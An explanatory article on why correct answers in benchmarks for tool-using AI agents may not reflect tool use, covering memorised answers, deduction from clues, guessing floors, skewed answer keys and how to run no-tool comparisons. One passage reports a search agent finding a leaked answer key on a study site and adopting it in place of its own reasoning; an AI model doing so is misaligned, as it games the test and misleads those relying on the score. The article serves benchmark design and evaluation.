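# Shortcut answers in benchmarks for tool-using AI agents: what models get right when the tool is taken away

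## Why a right answer does not show that the tool was used

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and read their results over several steps before it answers. The model itself only produces text. When developers connect it to a tool, such as a web search engine, a calculator or a company database, the model can write a request, which ordinary software carries out, and then read the result. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. The agent reasons about what it has so far, takes an action such as submitting a query, and receives an observation, which it takes into account when it reasons again. The loop ends when the agent answers instead of acting again. Web search in such a loop usually involves two operations, a search that returns a ranked list of links with short snippets and a visit that opens one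 of the pages.

Researchers measure how well agents use tools by testing them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with reference answers. A system's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, note that benchmarks for agents judge the final outcome, for instance by matching it against the reference answer or running tests on it. This is practical because there are many good ways to look for something and grading every step would be slow, but the score doesn't show how the agent reached the outcome.

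This matters more because models bring a great deal of parametric knowledge to each task. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. (The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) contains 500 pairs of questions. One question in each pair needs a tool, such as converting 100 US dollars to euros at the current rate, and the other needs only memory, such as giving the currency code for the euro.

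### The inference behind a tool score

People who read a benchmark score as a measure of tool use infer that the agent used the tool well because it correctly answered a question that needs the tool. Grading establishes that the answer was correct, but whoever wrote the question assumed that it needs the tool, and a benchmark can produce scores for years without anyone testing that assumption.

The assumption can fail on simple questions. *When Tools Get in the Way* classes a question asking for 5 miles in kilometres as needing a tool, but a model that has learned that a mile is about 1.609 kilometres can multiply by five and write 8.05 without calling anything. The dollar question looks similar but is a safer test of tool use, because exchange rates change and a rate learned in training goes out of date.

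Zhu and colleagues use the term "task validity" to mean that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability that the benchmark targets. One of their examples of a benchmark that lacks it is τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests, some of them for an airline. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the fare rules do not allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returns an empty response to every request therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks without opening a booking or reading a fare rule, while a working agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Zhu and colleagues found problems with task validity in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, though these include tasks that a capable agent cannot solve as well as tasks that an incapable one can.

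Checking the logs and counting only the answers for which the agent called the tool is of limited help, because the call may not have affected the answer. The agent may have got nothing useful from the tool, or used it to check an answer it already had. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), an analysis of agents that work with images as well as text, found that tool calls often only confirmed what the model already had, or helped with problems it could solve without them. With the tools disabled, accuracy often stayed about the same and occasionally rose.

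### Five routes to a right answer

The builders of a search benchmark intend agents to find the answer with the search tool. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, gives an example. The question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a Ph.D. An agent can find the abstract of *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, then a staff page from an institute in West Bengal, then a second author's page that lists a doctorate from Dublin. Together the three pages support every clue. A shortcut answer is a right answer reached by any route other than the one the benchmark is meant to measure, and there are at least four ways to produce one.

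The agent may have learned the answer in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, discusses a typical web-search question that asks for the name of a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. All the clues are fixed historical facts, so a model trained on enough text about the institution could name it without searching. Checking the training data for copies of the benchmark does not rule this out, because the model could have learned these facts without seeing the question.

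A model may also deduce the answer from clues in the question. One question in *LiveBrowseComp* asks for the name of a software product and hints that the name comes from a term to do with labour. It adds that an agency whose acronym is also an English question word published a technical report on that measure. The agency can only be the WHO, and the measure of labour most likely to interest a health agency is how long people work, which suggests the correct answer, WorkTime. Other names would fit the hint too, but this reasoning narrows the options to a short list. Older benchmarks had a similar problem. *LakeQA* (2026) recounts that models often answered questions in HotpotQA, which were meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, by using a single clue or an overlap in names. A later benchmark, MuSiQue, was designed to prevent such shortcuts.

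A model can also get the right answer by guessing. HotpotQA includes comparison questions, such as whether Kobe Bryant or Michael Jordan played more games in the NBA, and a coin toss gets half of these right. In *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark about scientific papers and their citations, picking options at random gets 25% of the questions right. The odds of guessing correctly are harder to see when a question has no fixed options but a few answers are much more common than the rest. For example, a model that says "credit card" when asked how a customer paid will often be right.

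Finally, the agent may come across a leaked answer key. Wang and colleagues traced a run in which Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from Alibaba, was working on a medical exam question when it opened a page on the study site Chegg that gave the correct answer. It dropped its own reasoning and adopted the answer on the page. The agent did use the tool, and the log contains a query, a visited page and a right answer, just as it would if the agent had found the answer honestly, but the run showed only that the agent could locate the exam.

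A model may also combine these routes. For example, it may half remember a name, deduce from a date that it fits, and run one search to make sure. Only finding the answer and stumbling on the answer key require the search tool, so researchers can test for the other routes by asking the same model the same questions without it. The model can still get answers right through memory, deduction or guessing.

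### What readers take the scores to mean

People read these scores as evidence of what agents can find out for themselves. A company that wants an agent to search its own contracts, or an analyst who wants one to follow last week's events, needs answers that no model has memorized. If a good part of a search benchmark score came from memory, the score is weak evidence of how an agent would do on their tasks. *REDSearcher* (2026), which presents a method for building search agents, reports that several strong competing systems kept a fair share of their accuracy without tools, so final accuracy alone can overstate how well they search. Final accuracy can also hide how well a model searches. In *AgentHop*, DeepSeek-chat had a low score without tools, gained more from them than any of the other 18 models, and finished within a few percentage points of Gemini-3 Pro. The two models look nearly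 equal on final scores, even though more of DeepSeek-chat's result came from using the tools.

### BrowseComp

Much of the evidence on this subject concerns BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It consists of 1,266 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, each with a short answer that is easy to check. One published example asks for a fictional character who occasionally breaks the fourth wall, has a backstory involving help from selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a TV show with fewer than 50 episodes that aired between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man.

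The questions are hard because their writers worked backwards from the answer. According to *LakeQA*, a writer started with a known fact and added constraints until only that fact satisfied them all. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer directly, and confirmed that leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's own deep research agent, failed on the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more constraints.

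This procedure makes an answer hard to search for but does much less to prevent a model from remembering it. Each question starts from a fact that was already on the web, where the developers of later models collect their training text. The check against existing models helps rule out remembered answers, but only for models that existed at the time.

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, publishes its own runs of the benchmark on its *BrowseComp* page. The page states the usual assumption that the model "doesn't need stored knowledge". That may well be true, but a model can still use stored knowledge. According to the page, a second model compares the agent's answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong, so "1988 to 1996" matches "1988-96" and a different entity fails.

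OpenRouter's results show that searching contributes a lot. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5, using the same search provider throughout, had an accuracy of 35.8% with a budget of one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with twenty-five. But the comparison doesn't include a run with no search at all, and the one-turn figure is not a substitute. In OpenRouter's sample run for the Plastic Man question, the agent used its search budget on two broad searches and stopped without answering, which counts as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly without searching. OpenRouter argues that memorisation is a poor shortcut here, because the questions take many steps of live search and because OpenAI distributes the dataset in encrypted form, with a marker string that helps developers keep it out of training data. But encryption protects only the list of questions and answers, and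 the facts behind them are still on the open web. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, given four tries at each question, got 44.5% right at least once with every tool removed.

### An invented benchmark of 200 questions

It is hard to tell how an agent reached a particular answer to a real web question, so a made-up case is easier to reason about. Suppose a shop keeps a record for each customer, and an agent has a tool that takes a customer number and returns the record. A benchmark asks the agent 200 questions, each about a different customer.

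| What the question asks for | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping city | 80 | To which city does the shop send customer 58213's orders? |
| Payment method | 60 | How does customer 20947 pay? |
| Year of registration | 60 | In which year did customer 73360 register? |

Only the lookup tool can show the records. The shop has never published them, so a model cannot have learned them in training or find the answers online. The customer numbers are random, so a low number does not indicate an early registration, and nothing else in the wording helps a model deduce the answer. Even so, this design does not ensure that every question needs the tool. A model can name the right city without seeing the customer's record by guessing a city where many of the customers live.

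## Guessing from common answers

Suppose that in the invented shop benchmark, London is the right answer to 40 of the 80 city questions, "card" to 45 of the 60 payment questions, and 2024 to 18 of the 60 year questions. The answer prior, usually written p(a | t), is the probability that a question of type t has answer a, before considering any evidence about the particular question. For London and the city questions, it is 40/80, or 0.5.

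A guesser that gives one answer to all 200 questions does best with "card", which is right 45 times, or 22.5%. But each question makes it obvious what kind of answer it wants, so a slightly smarter guesser can say London for every city, card for every payment and 2024 for every year. The guessing floor is the accuracy of this strategy:

guessing floor = Σₜ P(t) × maxₐ p(a | t)

Here P(t) is the share of questions of type t, and maxₐ p(a | t) is the prior probability of the most common answer to that type.

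| Question type | P(t) | Most common answer | Its prior | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping city | 0.40 | London | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Payment method | 0.30 | card | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Year of registration | 0.30 | 2024 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| All questions | 1.00 | | | 0.515 |

The guesser gets 103 of the 200 questions right, or 51.5%, without looking anything up. Varying its answers would lower its score. If the other 15 customers all paid by bank transfer, a guesser that matched the customers by answering "card" three quarters of the time and "bank transfer" the rest would get 62.5% of the payment questions right on average, instead of 75%.

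Guessing also inflates the score of an agent that uses the tool. If its lookups work for half the questions of each type and it guesses the rest, it scores about 76%, and a reader could easily conclude that the lookups work three times out of four.

The floor depends on how finely the questions are divided. Suppose 45 of the city questions mentioned that the customer pays in pounds and 35 mentioned euros. If London were right for 38 of the first group and Paris for 15 of the second, a guesser that used the currency would get 53 cities right instead of 40, and the floor for the whole benchmark would rise to 58%. If every question were its own type, the floor would be a meaningless 100%. So researchers need to fix the types in advance, or choose the guesses using one set of questions and test them on another.

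### The case of visual question answering

The best-known example of the problem comes from visual question answering, in which a model gets a picture and a question about it. The picture corresponds to the lookup tool in the shop. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They told the question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that required the image. Ten other people answered each question, and a model earned full marks for an answer that at least three of them had given.

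These precautions did not prevent guessing. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. Giving the most popular answer to each type of question, which is the guessing floor, scored 37.54%. That strategy got 71% on yes/no questions, 36% on questions about numbers and 9% on everything else. A neural network trained on the questions and answers without the pictures scored 50.39%, and adding the pictures raised its score only to 57.75%. On yes/no questions, the network without pictures scored 78%, while people who could not see the pictures scored 68%. Common sense therefore does not fully explain the network's score, and the network had probably also learned which answers this dataset favoured.

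Guessing common answers works partly because of how people write questions. The writers were looking at the picture, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. "Tennis" was right for 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many". The answers have to be balanced for each question. If "yes" and "no" were only equally common across the whole dataset, a model could still use the opening words to guess "yes" for "Is there a clock" and "no" for "Is the man standing", which usually has the answer "no".

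Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second picture for every question. Workers saw the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that cannot see the pictures gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. The answers became much more varied, and the accuracy of a text-only network fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, then rose to 43.01% after training on the new data. The best model that could see the pictures also dropped, from 60.36% to 54.22%, so it too had been relying on common answers.

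The repair was incomplete, since for 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable picture among the 24. In some cases, this was because the alternative is rare in photographs, such as a banana that isn't yellow.

Common answers had also made different models look alike. In a 2016 competition on the original data, the top four entries scored within 0.15 percentage points of each other on yes/no questions but differed by as much as 7.03 points on questions with more varied answers.

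Ten years later, the problem remains. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images and videos from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly with the images would keep half of that accuracy by guessing at random.

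In another experiment, they trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays left out. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain. Reading a model's explanation does not help much in spotting answers that don't rely on the image. When asked about pictures they had never received, the leading models described them in detail, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time.

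*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a visual benchmark that is harder to guess on. When the image is missing, models lose 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic version of each question, and they can't answer any sizable group of questions from the text alone.

### Skewed answer keys

A prior can come from the benchmark's answer key, how well known certain answers are, the model's tendency to favor some answers, or the options offered. These sources need different fixes, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

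Earlier visual benchmarks had skewed answer keys, and newer ones still do. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos. Always giving the most frequent answer for each task scores 34.0% on that benchmark. In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer, and books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them.

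To measure how much a model could gain from such patterns, Brown and colleagues divided each benchmark into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every question. Training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the score went from 34.2 to 33.6, so there was little to learn from patterns in the answer key. But GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to what it had learned in its original training. Balancing the answer key would therefore fix VSI-Bench but do very little for MMMU.

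A model can learn which answers are common in a benchmark without seeing the test questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 separate questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench, its score on the benchmark rose almost as much without the video (18.8 points) as with it (20.4 points). An agent trained on practice tasks from the same generator as its benchmark could learn the same kind of shortcut.

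Agent benchmarks can also have skewed answer keys, even when the answer is an action. Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent, which in effect guesses "do nothing" every time, passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks but only 6.0% of its retail tasks, where doing nothing is rarely enough. An agent that outputs all the data does slightly better, passing 40% and 9.6%. Guessing can therefore be a serious problem in one part of a benchmark and a mild one in another, and an average over both would hide the difference.

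### Famous answers

A guesser that has never seen the answer key can still pick the most famous option. This works if question writers prefer well-known things as correct answers and use obscure ones as the wrong options. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, Paris is by far the most written about, and a guesser might pick it without reading the question.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how well guessing the most common option works. They kept only the answer options from factual exam questions in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and from a public set of school science questions. For each set of options, they retrieved the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled in meaning. The option with the most passages counted as the most prevalent.

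Always choosing the option most common in Wikipedia beat random guessing on all four sets of human-written questions, by a modest 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points. On the three-option biopsychology questions, it scored 34.2%, compared with 33.3% for chance. The advantage was inconsistent when the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a larger and more varied collection of text. It also depended on which model wrote the wrong options when they were machine-generated. The strategy beat chance by as much as 14.0 points with wrong options from Qwen models, but did about as well as chance or worse with those from Gemma and GPT-OSS.

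These results probably don't measure fame alone, because the search used all the options together. An option that fits the group's common theme will attract passages even if it is not especially famous. In a survey of 106 people, an option's prevalence in Wikipedia was only weakly related to whether people recognised it, and where the relationship was statistically clear, it was negative. So fame in text gives a guesser a small advantage on questions like these, but a question writer cannot reliably identify the famous option by asking which one sounds familiar.

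### The model's own habits

Models also tend towards certain answers, which neither the answer key nor word frequency explains. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, in a single word, and repeated each request eight times. Any tree was acceptable, but 95% of the answers were "oak", and 95% of the tools named were "hammer". One answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 categories, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%.

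How often models met a word in training has some influence on how often they give it as an answer, but it does not determine their favourite. Parikh checked the answers against a list of word frequencies and found that the favourite was the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it got 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables, while "carrot" got 92% of them. If models had picked among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have made up 12% of answers on average, but they made up 63%. The more common words in a category did tend to get more answers.

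People's first answers differ from models' and vary more. In 20 categories for which researchers had recorded the first answers of American students, the top answer made up an average of 36% of the students' responses and 69% of the models'. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. This makes it hard for a benchmark builder to predict a model's guesses by looking up word counts or asking colleagues. The practical way to find out is to ask the model using the benchmark's exact wording, because wording can change the answer. When models had to name a painter in one word, they mostly answered Picasso, but van Gogh was the most common answer when they could answer freely.

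Models share these habits to a surprising degree. Even when they avoid the most common answer, they tend to choose the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, for example, it was mustard 91% of the time. So agreement between several models is weak evidence that any of them looked the answer up.

The census contains only correct answers, so it cannot show that habits raise scores. Whether they do depends on how often a model's habitual answers match the key. A model taking the shop benchmark does not know the proportions of answers in the key, so it relies on what it tends to say. If it says London, card and 2023, and 2023 is right for 12 of the 60 year questions, it scores 48.5%, slightly below the guessing floor, which is the score of a guesser that knows those proportions. A model that habitually said Manchester could do far worse. Real models can score above or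 below the floor, since they may also know things about individual questions.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how closely its usual guesses match a test's common answers. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on a set of facts called LAMA. A typical item gives a person's name and leaves the birthplace blank. The most common answer to each type of item in LAMA is correct for 22.04% of the items on average. The paper also tested BERT on a second set with the same types of fact, but with each answer appearing equally often, so that the most common answer was correct for only 1.68%. BERT gave its favourite answer to each type almost as often on the second set (27.12% of its responses, compared with 31.09% on LAMA), and its accuracy fell from 30.36% to 16.47%.

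They also found that a badly chosen question can score better than a good one. When asked where people had worked, BERT got 11.01% right with the phrase "used to work in" and 40.25% with "was born in", because the places it associates with births happened to match the answer key. Today's models know far more facts than BERT did, so guesses of this kind should account for less of their score on questions about well-known people. On records that no model has seen, models have little to rely on except such guesses. Further tests are needed to tell how much of a real score comes from guessing and how much from memory.

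### Cues in the options

Multiple-choice questions limit a model to a few options, and it can guess the right one from the options alone. The right option may be longer than the others or worded more carefully. A model may also favour a particular letter or choose the middle one of several numbers. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% on a task with five options and a fixed layout after the researchers removed all the images, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

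Researchers usually look for such cues with a choices-only test, in which the model sees the options but not the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave this test to 12 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

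Some of this success came from crude tricks. One question asked which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the trick stopped working.

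But the models' written reasoning more often described cleverer methods, such as eliminating false statements or inferring the missing question. When a model guessed the missing question in ARC, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it chose the right option and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, although this reasoning passed several standard checks. A model that has seen a benchmark may also recognise a question by its options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options. Accuracy on the other questions was close to the overall scores, so recognising old questions cannot be the main reason the models did well.

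*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit benchmarks. Three models see only the options, choose one, and guess what the question was. BenchMarker flags a question as having a shortcut if the majority choice is right but the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models could solve 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% were flagged. The flagged share was 12% for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 31% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

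The tool's model for comparing the two questions matched human judgments 82% of the time. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of ten models, so these shortcuts affect the models' scores more than their ranking.

If TruthfulQA were a benchmark of tool use, the full 83% would count as shortcut answers, not just the lower figure. BenchMarker is meant for tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a model that infers the missing question has shown some of the skill being tested. In a test of whether an agent can search or query a database, an answer worked out from the options is a shortcut, however clever the reasoning.

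### Which benchmarks are exposed

A benchmark with few possible answers is always vulnerable to guessing. However the correct answers are distributed, guessing can score at least 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options, as in *AgentHop*, and cues in the options can push the score higher. Free-text answers are easier to guess than they seem if only a few are common, as with the shop's payment methods. Questions whose answers are well-known people or places are at some risk too, although the Wikipedia results suggest that fame alone adds only a few points.

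Guessing common answers rarely works when the answers are free text and each one is right for only a question or two. Even in the original visual dataset, this strategy scored 9% on questions that did not ask for a number or a yes or no. It would score under 2% on the evenly spread set of facts that Cao and colleagues built.

BrowseComp appears to belong in this group, because an answer like Plastic Man is unlikely to be right for more than a handful of its questions. Guessing common answers can therefore explain very little of the 44.5% that a model scored on it in four tries without tools. Most of that score must come from memory or deduction.

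A benchmark builder can calculate the guessing floor from the answer key, without running a model. Rare answers keep that floor low only when the questions are open-ended. Converting the same questions to multiple choice with four options would make grading easier but raise the floor to 25%, even if nobody could have guessed the original answers.

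## How to run the test with the tool removed

A no-tool run (also called "closed-book" in papers) measures how much a particular model gets right without the tool. The model answers the same questions with the tool removed, and the share it gets right is its residual accuracy. The guessing floor can't measure this because it is the same for every model.

### The procedure

The two runs should differ in the tool and in as little else as possible. On the shop benchmark, the steps are:

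1. Run the agent with the lookup tool on all 200 questions. Save the answers, the exact model version and the settings.
2. Disconnect the tool in the software. Telling the model not to use it is not enough. Close any other route to the records too, such as a code tool with access to the database.
3. Rewrite the prompt so that it does not mention the tool. A model that reads "use the lookup tool" may write a request that nothing will carry out, or decline to answer, and the grader will mark it wrong even if it could have named the right city.
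4. Ask the same questions in the same words, with the same number of tries and the same sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer.
5. Grade both sets of answers with the same grader and the same rules.

The no-tool runs in *LiveBrowseComp* largely follow this pattern. The runs with and without tools both used four tries per question and the same answer format. Another language model graded each response by first extracting the final answer and then comparing it with the reference. It accepted abbreviations and aliases but not partly correct answers. Extracting the answer first helps because an agent that has searched may write a long report, while a model without tools may write one line.

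The prompts were harder to match. The default search prompt asked for a thorough investigation and warned against unsupported speculation. The no-tool prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain. If a model guesses more freely in the no-tool run, the tool will seem to add less than it does. The search runs partly offset this by requiring a final answer from any agent that reached its limit of 250 steps or ran out of room for text.

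### Choices that change the result

The no-tool score can depend more on whether the model has to answer than on anything else. On the shop benchmark, a model that may say "I don't know" could decline all 200 questions and score 0%, while the same model would score about 50% if it had to guess. The right rule depends on what the agent does when a lookup fails. If it guesses, its score with the tool includes some lucky guesses, so the no-tool run should require an answer too. Otherwise, those guesses will look like a benefit of the tool.

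The amount of reasoning allowed also matters, because a model that has to answer at once may miss an answer it could have deduced. *LiveBrowseComp* used different reasoning settings for different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered without extended reasoning, while ByteDance's Seed 2.0 reasoned at high effort. Models from the Kimi and GLM families reasoned up to a limit, after which the software made them answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest no-tool score of the six models on BrowseComp, 20.4%, which may partly reflect its settings. Differences in residual accuracy between models are therefore less reliable than they look.

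On multiple-choice questions, the order of the options can help a model that favours one letter. If C is right for 40% of the questions, a model that always picks C scores 40%. With four options per question, shuffling them lowers this to about 25%. Both runs should use the same shuffled order, so that the tool is the only difference between them.

### Tool lift and the correction for guessing

Tool lift is the simplest measure of what the tool adds:

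tool lift = accuracy with the tool − residual accuracy

Suppose an agent gets 160 of the 200 shop questions (80%) right with the lookup tool. Without it, the model gets 103 (51.5%) right, which happens to equal the guessing floor. The tool lift is the difference between the two scores, 28.5 percentage points.

A second measure adjusts a score for the guessing floor:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

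This puts the best guesser at 0% and a perfect score at 100%. The agent's 80% becomes 28.5/48.5, or 58.8%, and its residual accuracy becomes 0%. A model that scores 48.5% without the tool, because its habitual guesses match the answer key less often, gets −6.2%.

A corrected residual accuracy well above zero means the model has some information about individual questions. On a public benchmark, that information could come from memory. On the shop benchmark there is nothing to remember, so if a model scored 65% without the tool (27.8% after correction), the builder should look for a leak, such as a prompt that contains some of the records.

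Subtracting the floor makes sense only when the model has to answer. A model that declines when unsure makes few lucky guesses, so the subtraction would penalise it for guesses it never made.

### Comparing the runs question by question

Two totals can hide a lot of movement between them. A table of the results for each question shows it:

| | Right without the tool | Wrong without the tool | Total |
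|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the tool | 95 | 65 | 160 |
| Wrong with the tool | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 103 | 97 | 200 |

With the tool, the agent correctly answered 65 questions that it got wrong without it. It also got 8 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the tool, perhaps because it mistyped a customer number and read the wrong record. Subtracting 8 from 65 and dividing the result by 200 again gives a tool lift of 28.5 points.

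McNemar's test uses the same two numbers to check whether the lift could be due to chance. It ignores the 127 questions with the same result in both runs. If the tool made no difference, each of the other 73 would be as likely to be answered correctly only with the tool as only without it, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 65 to 8 would be less than one in a billion. A split of 12 to 5 would give a lift of 3.5 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

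Two methods can have the same total score but succeed on different runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an agent's failed run and has to find the step where the agent went wrong. On one of these, GPT-4.1, which could read every step so far, found the error in 82 of 163 runs. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step also found the error in 82. Only 36 of these runs were the same, so each method succeeded on 46 runs where the other failed. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that reading the earlier steps made no difference.

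Xu and Gao use "residual accuracy" differently, to mean the full model's accuracy on the cases that the restricted model gets wrong. GPT-4.1 got 46 of those 81 cases right, or 56.8%. The equivalent for the shop agent is 65 of 97, or 67.0%.

### How unaided answers raise the score

A benchmark score mixes what the agent could do unaided with what it achieved through the tool, and a simple formula separates them. Let b be the share of questions that the model can answer unaided, and assume that it still gets all of these right when it has the tool. The rest make up a share of 1 − b. If the agent gets a fraction s of those right, its score S is:

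S = b + (1 − b)s

Rearranging gives s = (S − b) / (1 − b). This has the same form as the correction for guessing, with residual accuracy in place of the floor, so it removes correct answers that came from memory and deduction as well as from guessing.

So a model can score higher without searching any better. If s stays at 50% while b rises from 20% to 40%, the score rises from 60% to 70%. The formula also helps compare how much different models gain from tools, because a model that already answers many questions unaided has less to gain. On BrowseComp, counting a question as solved if any of four tries was right, tools raised the open model MiniMax M2.5 by 28.5 points from 44.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 49.4 points from 20.4%, according to *LiveBrowseComp*. By the formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 62% of the questions it could not answer unaided and MiniMax M2.5 about 51%, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro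 leads by 11 points on this measure, compared with 21 points when measured by the raw gains.

The formula is exact only if the tool never turns a right answer into a wrong one. For the shop agent, it gives an s of 58.8%, but the table shows that the agent correctly answered 67.0% of the 97 questions the model couldn't answer unaided. The estimate is too low because the agent gave wrong answers to 8 of the 103 questions the model could answer unaided. If h is the share of right unaided answers that become wrong with the tool, the full formula is S = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)s. With h = 8/103 and s = 65/97, S is 80%, which matches the agent's score. Calculating h requires the results for each question, but many papers publish only the totals.

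### What repeated tries do to a score

Models often give different answers to the same question on different tries, so researchers usually run each question several times. They can then report the average accuracy over k tries, called avg@k, or the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once, called pass@k. The two can be far apart. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right on each try, and the tries are independent, then its probability of at least one right answer is:

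1 − (1 − p)^k

A pass@4 score needs its own guessing baseline, because it counts a question as correct if any of four tries is correct. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, four independent guesses have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including a right answer. Picking at random among four options scores 25% on average for a single try but 68% at pass@4. Extra tries help less when the guesses vary less, and they don't help at all if the model answers "London" every time.

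A pass@k score alone does not give a model's average accuracy. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools. If it was right on every attempt at the questions it solved, its average accuracy was also 44.5%, which would look like solid memory. If it was right only once in four attempts at each, its average was 11.1%, which would look like occasional lucky guesses or half-remembered names.

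This uncertainty also affects the tool lift. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 averaged 60.4% on BrowseComp, so its lift in average accuracy could be from 15.9 to 49.3 points. Average accuracy is the better basis for tool lift because users normally get one answer from an agent. pass@k is more useful to a benchmark builder who wants to catch every question that a model can sometimes answer without tools.

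### Which questions need the tool depends on the model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, set a much stricter standard for answering unaided. They ran four fairly small models ten times on each question without tools, and called a question "tool-necessary" for a model if any of the ten runs failed. Of the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, 14.4% were tool-necessary for Qwen3-8B and 52.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Whether a question needs a calculator therefore depends partly on the model, so a no-tool run on last year's model is weak evidence of which questions this year's model can answer unaided.

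The label also depends on the number of runs, because every extra run is another chance to fail. The share of tool-necessary arithmetic problems, averaged over the four models, rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so the question would probably count as tool-necessary. The same question would almost certainly count as answerable without the tool under pass@4. Both labels are valid, but a paper that reports how many questions need a tool has to state which rule it used.

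Asking the model whether it needs the tool takes much less compute than running it ten times, but its answers are unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it needed to search, it answered no for all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, although it had failed at least once on 28% of them. The model's tool calls don't show what it needs either. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 arithmetic problems that it had solved unaided in all ten runs.

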